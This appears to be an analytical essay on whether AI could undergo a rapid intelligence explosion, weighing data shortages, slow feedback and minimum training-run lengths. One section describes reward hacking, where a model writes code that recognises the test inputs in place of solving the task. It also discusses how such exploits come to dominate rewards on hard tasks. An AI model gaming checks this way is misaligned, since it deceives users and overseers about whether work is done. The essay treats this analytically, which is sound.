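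Once AI surpasses human experts, people can no longer supply better examples, so AI systems have to make them. A system can spend a long time on a problem, produce a better solution than usual, and train its successor to give that solution directly. This works when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics and programming tasks with verifiable rewards. Human experts already build some training environments around tasks they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check.

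Davidson expects progress to slow once, when it passes the ceiling. He adds that the slowdown may be small, because data in many fields are already close to the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed. Progress in those fields is weak evidence about what happens above the ceiling, because companies can still buy expert work as they approach it.

Experiments in which models learn from other models' output provide more direct evidence. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) defines model collapse as a progressive loss of accuracy when models are repeatedly retrained on AI-generated data. For example, a program might estimate the variance of people's heights from 100 measurements, using the simple average of squared deviations. It then draws 100 imaginary heights from its estimate, uses them to estimate the variance again, and repeats the process. Each round shrinks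 the variance by 1% on average, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original variance is left. If half of each sample consists of new measurements of real people, the variance stays within about 2% of its true value on average.

The study found that the same remedy works in more complex statistical models, where mixing in fresh real data each round keeps the error bounded however often the process repeats. But a self-improving system also has to get better every round. According to *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), keeping all earlier data alongside the new synthetic data prevents collapse but doesn't improve performance from one round to the next. The paper also notes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated the methods for filtering synthetic data.

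Theoretical results differ on whether synthetic data helps. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes earlier work on "strong" collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data can't remove. For a simple linear model, the paper itself gives an exact condition under which training in two stages, with synthetic and real data, works better than training on the same real data alone.

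Tests on language models are more encouraging, at least for a single round. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily make a model worse, and that mixing synthetic and natural text in the right proportions can help substantially. Most of the benefit came from text that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style text written by a model often reduced performance, even when most of the mixture was natural text.

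Another method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, trains a model to write one document from a related one and adds the results to the training data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. It used no stronger model as a teacher, but it needed extra computation to find pairs of related documents and write new ones. A system that relied on such methods to ease a shortage of data might therefore run short of chips instead.

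These results support Davidson's view that synthetic data can help, but they don't show a chain of systems teaching each other to ever higher levels. The most successful methods rework material people have already written. To go beyond human level, systems would need "fresh real data" from another source, such as the results of programs and experiments, which AI research can produce in large amounts inside a data centre.

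### Techniques with no literature

Davidson starts the software intelligence explosion at the point where a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects those systems to be faster and more knowledgeable than people but still worse at learning from few examples. They would know today's methods well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them.

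When AI invents a method as important as the Transformer, the network design behind present-day language models, there is no existing body of writing about it for models to learn from. A few papers by the inventors wouldn't be enough, since models didn't learn to use the Transformer from its original paper. AI systems would have to produce a large and varied set of examples. Davidson calls this extra work a "paradigm tax". He thinks AI might even fall below human level at research for a while, because its own inventions would have made its training out of date.

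The findings on textbook-style text suggest that this tax could be considerable. If no human has explained a method, a system has no explanations to rephrase and would have to write the textbook itself. But it could also run the new method thousands of times and train on the results, a kind of data that the synthetic textbooks in that study lacked.

Davidson expects better learning techniques to eventually remove the need for ever more data. Once models learn new concepts as efficiently as people do, a few papers will be enough. But he doesn't expect that until late in the intelligence explosion. A reader of Forethought's newsletter commented that good research judgement in a changing field may itself require learning from few examples. If so, the explosion might not start until someone had solved this problem, which Davidson expects to be solved during the explosion. Davidson replies that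 AI could compensate by checking, testing and thinking for longer, and that people would continue to do the tasks for which there is little data. This is plausible for a speed-up over months, but people wouldn't have time to contribute much in a takeoff of a few days.

### Is the handicap equal at every stage?

Davidson's case rests on the claim that losing human data makes every later step harder by about the same amount, which would delay an explosion but not stop it. In his example, without a shortage, AI takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage makes both steps 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half.

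The handicap doesn't have to be exactly equal for progress to keep accelerating. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the lengths of two successive steps without a shortage, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ the factors by which the shortage lengthens them. The second step is still shorter than the first if

*h*₂ / *h*₁ < *t*₁ / *t*₂

In Davidson's example the right-hand side is 4, so the factor would have to rise from 1.5 to 6 before acceleration stopped. In an explosion that accelerates less sharply, a much smaller rise would stop the acceleration. His conclusion is therefore safest if the explosion is already very fast for other reasons.

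The handicap could grow in several ways. Human data might gradually lose their relevance, covering three quarters of what a system needs at one step, half at the next, and then a quarter. This can only delay an explosion, because the handicap stops growing once none of the human data are relevant. It would be more serious if superhuman work gets harder to check the further it goes beyond what earlier systems understood, because the handicap would then have no obvious limit. It would also have no obvious limit if each generation has to think many times longer than the last to produce examples better than its own ordinary work, while the number of chips stays the same.

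The handicap could also shrink if researchers found a better way to learn from synthetic data, which would make every later technique easier to teach. Davidson mentions that data quality may have been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human ceiling. If so, a growing handicap was already slowing past progress. The handicap would stop growing at the ceiling, so progress might accelerate more than past trends suggest.

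Nobody has measured how *h* changes over generations of AI above human level, because none exist. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. That figure is an expert's judgement, not the result of an experiment or a fitted model. Even if it is right, a takeoff that would otherwise last three days would last at most six.

### Learning everyone else's job

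The data premise is stronger for work outside AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance organisation GovAI, accepts in his essay that AI might automate AI research, but he argues that a data centre cut off from the economy could not then become superhuman at everything else, because the relevant data don't exist for most tasks. Even a system that learned a thousand times more efficiently would still need some data to learn from.

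Reed distinguishes records of a task from writing about it. Code on the internet is a product of programming, but a biography of a president only describes politics. He compares training on such descriptions to teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows whether customers will buy a new product until someone offers it to them, so even a perfect simulator would lack the answer.

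He told Transformer that the same problem affects AI research, which relies on unwritten skills, such as research taste and running huge clusters of chips, and on studies that nobody has done. This objection is weaker against an explosion in software, because AI systems inside a company can do AI research all day and see what works. In the essay, Reed accepts that companies benefit from being their own customers in coding.

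*Training AI will take longer than you think* (David Hugh-Jones, Wyclif's Dust, 2025) makes a related point about tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Even a very clever person needs time to learn a new job, and Hugh-Jones expects AI to master fields one by one for the same reason. Patel likewise expects companies to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

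Davidson answers that learning algorithms carry over to new fields even though trained models don't. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go. The Transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Developers could therefore refine an efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and confirm that it works on a few real jobs. Reed doubts that they could compare such algorithms properly without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

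Davidson's examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but they are weaker evidence of how much data it will need there. As Byrnes pointed out in the LessWrong discussion, AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games of self-play. It transferred to new games because it could generate as much practice as it needed in each, which a system learning to work in a company's accounts department couldn't do. The human brain is better evidence, since it learns unfamiliar work from little data, but nobody knows how to build an algorithm that does the same.

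To show how quickly companies could gather the data, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. That would give about 333 years of experience per job (1,000 × 4 / 12). At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about 670,000 hours, or roughly eight 40-year careers. That would be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but it might be too little for current methods, since Patel reports that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks.

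A thousand four-month recordings also can't show any project longer than four months from start to finish, as a single 333-year record could. Reed expects that the first round of recording would fail even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, and that people would need time to learn how to use the new kind of data. For illustration, three four-month rounds, with two months after each of the first two to work out what was missing, would take 16 months. McIntyre also says that recordings of experts at work are likely to be too unstructured for current methods. Davidson's plan assumes a learner that can use messy data, as apprentices do. If that learner exists, most of the repeated rounds become unnecessary.

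Companies may also refuse to share their data. Davidson thinks AI developers could pay enough to persuade them, or train a separate model for each company's exclusive use. But in one of his examples, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry earns $5 and the third firm gets $4 of it, so each firm has a reason to be the one that refuses. Davidson still guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That would be a very fast change to the economy, but far slower than a hard takeoff.

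### What would make the data premise fail

For a hard takeoff in AI research alone, the data premise fails if all of these are true:

1. AI systems can keep improving on existing data, the results of their own experiments and material they write themselves.
2. They can make examples better than their ordinary work, and recognise the bad ones, without waiting for people.
3. From one round to the next, the extra effort this takes grows by a smaller factor than the one by which the rounds would otherwise shorten.
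4. Making the material for all the remaining rounds takes no more than a few days in total.

The first condition is plausible for software, and the second already holds in parts of mathematics and programming. Nobody has measured the third. The fourth is the most demanding, and Davidson doesn't claim it, since even his example without any shortage takes five months.

To become superhuman at most other work within days, a system would also need knowledge of that work. Either companies must have recorded enough of it before AI reaches human level, or the system must learn at least as efficiently as people do and get immediate access to workplaces. The amount of experience available might not limit such an efficient learner, because recording a thousand people for three eight-hour days would produce 24,000 hours of data, or twelve working years. But the recordings would not show any effects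 of decisions that take longer than three days to appear.

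## How much of the feedback must come from people or the physical world?

A system with plenty of material to learn from still has to find out which of its attempts were good. The feedback premise is that this information often comes only as fast as people or the physical world can provide it. The best evidence against this premise comes from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. They reached superhuman strength at board games within days, without anyone judging their moves.

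### Learning Go from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of Go. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it then played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Its neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability **p** for each possible move, and an estimate *v* of who will win. Before each move, the program also runs a search. It plays out 1,600 short continuations in its memory, mostly along moves that the network rates highly, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a second set of probabilities, **π**, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

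*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here (*z* − *v*)² is the error in the predicted result, and −**π** · log **p** is large when the first guess differs from the outcome of the search. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search raises that to 60%. Training then pushes the network's estimate towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The network can keep learning from the search because the search always plays better than the network's first guess. After a longer run of 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 when it searched. A gap of 200 points already means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

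After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days played 29 million games against itself and then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

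In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed most of what was specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. They trained a separate copy for each of three games, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match of 100 games |
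|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Lost none to Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 60 and lost 40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make Good's intelligence explosion seem less far-fetched, but the comparison fits only in part. Good's machine designs its successor, whereas AlphaGo Zero changed only its weights, using a fixed learning algorithm written by people. It is an example of one system learning very quickly, from nothing to beyond the best humans in three days, rather than of a series of machines that each build a better one.

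### Why board games are so quick to learn

Go, chess and shogi allow this kind of training because their rules are exact, simulating them takes little computation, and every game has an unambiguous result. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules. The program used them to work out which position follows each move, recognise the end of a game and score it, so the rules provided both its practice environment and its feedback.

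A fast simulator matters more than it may seem, because the program improves only by playing again after it has learned something. In chess, 5,000 chips played 44 million games in nine hours, which is 8,800 games per chip, or one every 3.7 seconds. If each game had taken four hours, like a slow game between people, 8,800 games in a row would have taken four years. Playing all 44 million games at once would take only four hours, but every game would be between two beginners making random moves.

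Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. These problems have some but not all of the three properties. The laws of physics are exact, but simulating a material precisely can take far longer than a game of chess, and a material that looks good in simulation may still crack or cost too much to make.

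### Verifiable rewards

Language models get automatic verdicts too, in the form of verifiable rewards. One round of training with them goes roughly like this:

1. The model gets a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and writes several attempts, say eight.
2. A program checks each attempt and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's own score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
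4. It adjusts the weights so that every token of the right attempts becomes more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.
5. The changed model goes on to the next tasks.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a problem one time in four has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸), but a model that solves it one time in a thousand has less than a 1% chance. AlphaZero could start from random play because some games of random moves still end in a win, but a language model that starts from random words will never prove a theorem by accident. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), this is why developers now rely on "mid-training", a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model studies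 many examples of the kind of work it will do. So even where grading is automatic, much of the preparation comes from human work.

### Tasks that a model sets for itself

In self-play, the difficulty adjusts automatically because a player always faces an opponent of its own strength. A language model that invents its own exercises needs another way to find the right difficulty. It could, for example, write a short program, choose an input, and try to predict the output without running the program. The computer runs the program to get the correct answer, so nobody needs to mark the exercise, and the training software can favour programs whose output the model predicts correctly about half the time. Maths works in much the same way. Transformer describes how an AI can produce a large supply of problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and use them to train later models.

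A computer can supply any number of exercises, but it can't determine whether they are worth doing. A model might become very good at predicting the output of programs that nobody would ever write. Chess avoids this problem because the only goal is to win. In most other fields, someone has to choose exercises that build useful skills and find out later whether they did.

When no program can check the answers, a model might treat its own most common answer as correct. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question 25 times independently. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is right about 15% of the time. Training on the majority answer would therefore make the model more reliable on questions it usually gets right, but it would also reinforce the mistakes it usually makes. Correcting those mistakes requires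 feedback from outside the model.

### When passing the check isn't the same as doing the task

Another weakness of automatic checkers is that a model learns whatever earns the reward. If a coding task comes with ten tests, a model can write a program that solves the problem, or one that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both programs earn the full reward, so training does not favour the first, and the second may be easier to find.

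The share of rewarded attempts that are exploits rises as tasks get harder. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred exploits a flaw in the tests, whatever the task. On an easy task that the model solves honestly half the time, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are exploits (0.01 / 0.51). On a hard task that it solves honestly once in a thousand attempts, about 91% are (0.01 / 0.011). A checker that worked well on easy tasks would therefore mostly reward cheating on hard ones, and training on those rewards would make exploits more common in the next round.

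AlphaZero had no flawed checker to exploit, since winning under the rules was the whole aim. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* defends reinforcement learning but explicitly assumes that the reward is specified perfectly, so its defence doesn't carry over to tasks with a flawed checker. Developers can keep some tests hidden, use several different checkers or have people read a sample of the solutions. Hidden tests add little delay, but human review is slow and may become much less useful once reviewers can no longer follow the work. In a self-improving system, a more capable model might find more flaws to exploit, but it could also build better tests. We don't know which of these abilities would grow faster, and that determines whether faulty checkers would delay an explosion or stop it.

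### How much one verdict can teach

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that these verdicts contain remarkably little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares them with the feedback in pretraining. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token (log₂ 65,536 = 16). Later in training it can predict many tokens, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict, which provides at most one bit. For tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens, in which case it would learn about a millionth as much per token as in pretraining.

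Even the one bit is a best case. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This equals 1 when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, because the result is then rarely a surprise. It is a further reason to train on tasks of the right difficulty, and it makes it expensive to turn a model that is right 99 times in 100 into one that is almost never wrong.

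Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than that from either kind of training. He adds that a checker giving partial credit can convey more than one bit. The bits may also differ in value, since whether the model succeeded at a task matters more for that task than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* builds a reply on this last point. It notes that in practice reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and that large gains sometimes appear within ten. It argues that the number of bits is not what matters, because training the model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well, despite providing far more bits from the same text. Its explanation is that most of those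 extra bits concern incidental word choices, while the single bit at the end is entirely about whether the task succeeded.

The reply explains convincingly why reinforcement learning works, but it accepts that the bits are few and that they suffice only because pretraining has already brought the model close to the skill. Reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch, and the post says that it improves the rewarded task while doing little for others. Ord similarly concludes that reinforcement learning produces great depth in a narrow area. Training a DeepMind program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

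Researchers also disagree about how much models would gain from more reinforcement learning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that 10,000 times more of it improves a model about as much as 100 times more computation when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but it matters less for the speed of a takeoff than the number of verdicts needed. Reinforcement learning needs many verdicts to teach a skill that is far from anything the model can already do, because the model then has to learn many bits.

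### Verdicts that take hours, months or decades

Much of the feedback can't come from a program. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The cars improved through a loop similar to AlphaZero's, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn from the last.

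A made-up example shows why such a loop is slow. Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that a new version causes fewer than one serious crash per million miles. They need about three million miles without a serious crash, because if the true rate were one per million, the chance of driving that far without one would be *e*⁻³, or 5%. A thousand cars that each drive 200 miles a day would take 15 days. To confirm that the next version is ten times as safe, the same fleet would need 150 days. Such feedback gets slower as the system gets better, so it could stop an acceleration rather than just delay it, unless the fleet grows as well. Simulated roads help, but no exact rules describe how other drivers behave, and a simulator contains only the behaviour its builders thought of or recorded.

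How much slow feedback limits a system's improvement depends on how many rounds fit into the time available. In each round, the system makes its attempts, waits for feedback, and changes before trying again. A period of 100 days has 2,400 hours, enough for 300 successive rounds of eight-hour tasks or 144,000 rounds of one-minute tasks.

| Time until the verdict | Rounds in 3 days | Rounds in 100 days | Rounds in a year |
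|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4,320 | 144,000 | 525,600 |
| 8 hours | 9 | 300 | 1,095 |
| 1 week | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| 30 days | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Running more copies gives more verdicts per round without increasing the number of rounds. Ten thousand copies working on eight-hour tasks would collect three million verdicts in 100 days, but in only 300 rounds. At one bit each, those verdicts would carry at most 375 kilobytes of information. If the large gains sometimes seen within ten steps also occurred with longer tasks, ten rounds of eight-hour tasks might be enough to improve a skill the model nearly has. Those rounds would take just over three days. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on projects that last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Ten rounds of such projects would take ten months.

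A company might try to get more rounds by overlapping them, starting a new batch of eight-hour tasks every hour and updating the model whenever a batch finishes. Each update would then rely on attempts by a model that was eight hours out of date. Older game-playing programs learned well from old attempts, but *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language model training as so sensitive that even moderately outdated attempts can make it stall or collapse. A better algorithm may remove this problem, but the company would still have to wait eight hours for the result of each task.

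The eight hours are elapsed time, though, not hours of human work. If the task is all thinking and typing, an AI that works 50 times as fast as a person finishes it in under ten minutes. Only the time spent waiting for something else stays the same.

### Could cleverer experimenters get their answers sooner?

Loosemore (2011) argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that much of this waiting is avoidable. He conceded that some experiments can't be replaced by many shorter ones run in parallel, but he thought many others are slow only because nobody has found a faster way to get the same information. For example, an engineer studying how chips form might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one might learn the same thing from a few tiny experiments.

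His main argument was that research laboratories today complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. It would be a strange coincidence, he wrote, if they had run short of talent just as they reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments. If the world had twice as many scientists, some would surely find quicker methods.

This is a good reason to think that experiments could go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show how much faster. Suppose a project takes a year, of which people spend nine months thinking and three months waiting for results. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times as fast, the thinking takes less than seven hours and scientists are no longer scarce, but the project still takes about three months. To finish the project within a day, the AI would also have to make the experiments more than a hundred times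 as fast, which may be possible for some experiments and impossible for others.

Drug trials are the hardest case for Loosemore, because researchers need to observe a process in the human body. Transformer gives the example of anti-ageing drugs, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work. It reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that such experiments would delay even a very capable AI. A cleverer researcher could look for an early sign in the blood that predicts a long life, but somebody would first have to confirm that a drug which improves the sign also makes people live longer. Old medical records might help with the prediction, but they can't show the effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

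Loosemore's standard for an explosion was also much looser than a hard takeoff. He would use the word even if AI took a century to become a thousand times as capable as a person, and his estimate that a thousand years of science might then arrive in one year assumed that physical experiments wouldn't delay it. If his argument is right, it rebuts the view that slow experiments would stop progress from accelerating, but it doesn't make a takeoff within days any more likely.

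### Is AI research more like Go or like driving?

An AI can postpone studying ageing until it is superintelligent, but it needs feedback on AI research itself before then. How long that feedback takes varies a great deal. The times in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Kind of work | How researchers find out whether it succeeded | Time until the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A faster piece of code | Run it, compare the output and measure the time | Seconds to minutes |
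| A better way to train a small model | Train the model and test it | Minutes to days |
| The same method at the largest scale | Train a full-sized model | Weeks to months |
| A new direction of research | See whether years of work on it lead anywhere | Months to years |

AI already does some of the work that can be checked quickly. Forethought mentions systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. Scientific American describes DeepMind's AlphaDev, which discovered faster sorting methods that programmers now use. A computer can measure success directly in all of these cases. The same article notes that AI systems at the time still relied on people to design experiments and decide which changes were real progress, and this work is the hardest to check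 quickly.

Tom Reed told Transformer that an automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms. He expects many small frictions of this kind to add several years to a takeoff. This is only a prediction, but it fits a simple calculation. If a fundamental idea takes a year to develop before anyone can tell whether it was good, a system gets one round of feedback a year on its judgement of such ideas, however many it pursues at once.

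A system might still learn research judgement from faster substitutes. It could run thousands of complete hour-long projects on tiny models and see which of its hunches were right. It could also practise by predicting the results of experiments that a company has already run, if those results were kept out of its training data. It would then get feedback immediately, even if the original experiment took three months. AI companies have large private records of such experiments, so this may be one of the more promising ways around the feedback premise. Its weakness is that those experiments tested older ideas. Someone excellent at predicting the results of research from before the Transformer would not necessarily have recognised the Transformer as important. The narrowness of reinforcement learning also gives some reason to doubt that judgement learned on tiny models will carry over to large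 ones.

The system would then have to decide how far to trust that judgement without a full-scale test. If every new generation has to wait a month for such a test, a hard takeoff is impossible, and Forethought's mathematics rules out growth towards infinity within a finite time, however large each improvement is. If the system skips the tests, it can go as fast as its small experiments allow, but its mistakes accumulate. Suppose 90% of the changes that look good on small models also help at full scale. After ten untested generations with one major change each, the chance that all ten changes were good is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The system could also keep going while the slow tests run in the background, but whenever one failed, it would have to go back and discard everything it had built on the mistake.

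## Can training be made short enough for a hard takeoff?

Even if an AI company has all the data it needs and trusts its small experiments enough to skip the slow full-scale tests, it still has to run the training computation to get a better model. For frontier models this takes about three months, which is far too long for a hard takeoff. Whether shorter runs would make one possible depends on how much companies can shorten the computation and whether each generation can train faster than the last.

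### How long training takes now

According to Epoch AI's list of training runs, GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 100 and Llama 3.1-405B 89. The latest language models on the list, both from 2025, are xAI's Grok 3, which took 90 days, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, which took 133. GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

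Training runs got longer even though companies used more and faster chips, because they chose to train much larger models. Grok 3's run used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 3.9 × 10²⁴ a day. At that rate, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would take less than six days and GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ about two hours, if training the smaller models could keep all the chips busy. Repeating an old run is therefore already quick, but training a model that is better than all earlier ones still takes months.

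Companies also have a reason to limit how long they train a model, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a run that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) put the longest worthwhile run at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI now puts it at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

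A short calculation gives the same figure. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length ℓ that must finish by a fixed date achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

ℓ · *e*^(−*g*ℓ)

which is largest when ℓ = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year, and the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months.

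By the same reasoning, companies would shorten their training runs during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, the best length for a run would fall to 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.4 months. Three-day runs would be best only once efficiency doubled about every two days.

### What sets the minimum

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Each step of training changes the weights by the average correction from a batch of text. Many chips can share the work on one batch, but the next step can't begin until that batch is finished, because it starts from the updated weights.

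With larger batches, training needs fewer steps to get through the same text. This works well while the average correction is still imprecise. Once it is precise, adding more text to the batch helps little, much as a pollster who has already asked 10,000 people learns little from asking another 10,000. Researchers call the size at which the benefit falls off the critical batch size.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens*, quotes an older formula for the trade-off, by McCandlish and colleagues:

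(*K*/*K*ₘᵢₙ − 1)(*D*/*D*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

Here *K* is the number of steps and *D* the number of training tokens needed to reach a given quality. *K*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of steps needed with unlimited data, and *D*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest amount of data needed with unlimited steps. A run with twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum data, while a run with 1.1 times the minimum number of steps needs 11 times the minimum data. Cutting the steps by 45% therefore multiplies the computation for the whole run by 5.5, and no amount of extra data brings the number of steps below *K*ₘᵢₙ.

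Schaipp objects that the formula makes the smallest possible batch the best use of data, which isn't what researchers find with the usual training methods. He proposes a different law for the prediction error,

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β + *C*/*K*^γ

where *N* is the number of weights and *M* the batch size in tokens. The law also implies a minimum number of steps, because neither a larger model nor a larger batch can reduce the last term. In one of his two sets of training runs, however, the fitted value of *E* was about zero, as if a good enough model could predict every word of a text with certainty. The law may therefore be unreliable far beyond the runs to which he fitted it.

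Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the size of useful batches more directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from different stages of training. They continued training from each copy for two billion tokens at each of several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. This critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. They then trained a new 1B model, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice during training. It did slightly better than the original with 43% fewer steps.

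The useful batch size also grows with the total amount of text, but more slowly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size is 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the total number of training tokens. If a new generation of models needs 100 times as much text, its batches can be about nine times as large, so training still takes more than eleven times as many steps. Unless researchers find ways to train models on less text, the minimum length of a run rises from one generation to the next.

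Each step also takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out this minimum for the hardware of the time. They assume a model of 100 blocks, each of which has to do two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. That makes 400 multiplications in a row. Each takes at least about nine microseconds, including the time for chips to exchange results, however many chips share the work. The minimum length of a run is therefore

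4 × *L* × *t* × (*D*/*b*)

where *L* now stands for the number of blocks, *t* for the nine microseconds and *b* for the batch size. One step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With batches of four million tokens, a run on ten trillion tokens has 2.5 million steps and takes at least two and a half hours. If the same run lasts 90 days, each step takes about three seconds, so the delays between chips account for only about a thousandth of the time.

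Before companies reached this limit, they would start to waste computing power, because when they split a batch among more chips, each chip has less to calculate and spends more of its time waiting for data. For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this waste becomes serious above roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that runs above about 2 × 10³¹ are impossible with any number of chips. They also assume that a model twice as large needs twice as much text, which means twice as many steps but four times as many operations. The largest feasible run therefore grows with the square of the time available, so the shortest time for a run grows with the square root of its size.

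| Run | Operations | Actual length | Shortest without much waste | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days | 12 days | 9 hours |
| Hypothetical larger run | 10²⁹ | None yet | 200 days | 6 days |

These times are uncertain by a factor of three to ten, because the authors consider their limits on run size uncertain by a factor of ten to a hundred. Their batches of four million tokens may also be too small, since Merrill and colleagues found no harm up to about 17 million. Batches of that size would cut the minimum times to about a quarter. Communication ten times faster, which the authors think is about the most that anything like present technology could offer, would cut the times in the last column by another factor of ten.

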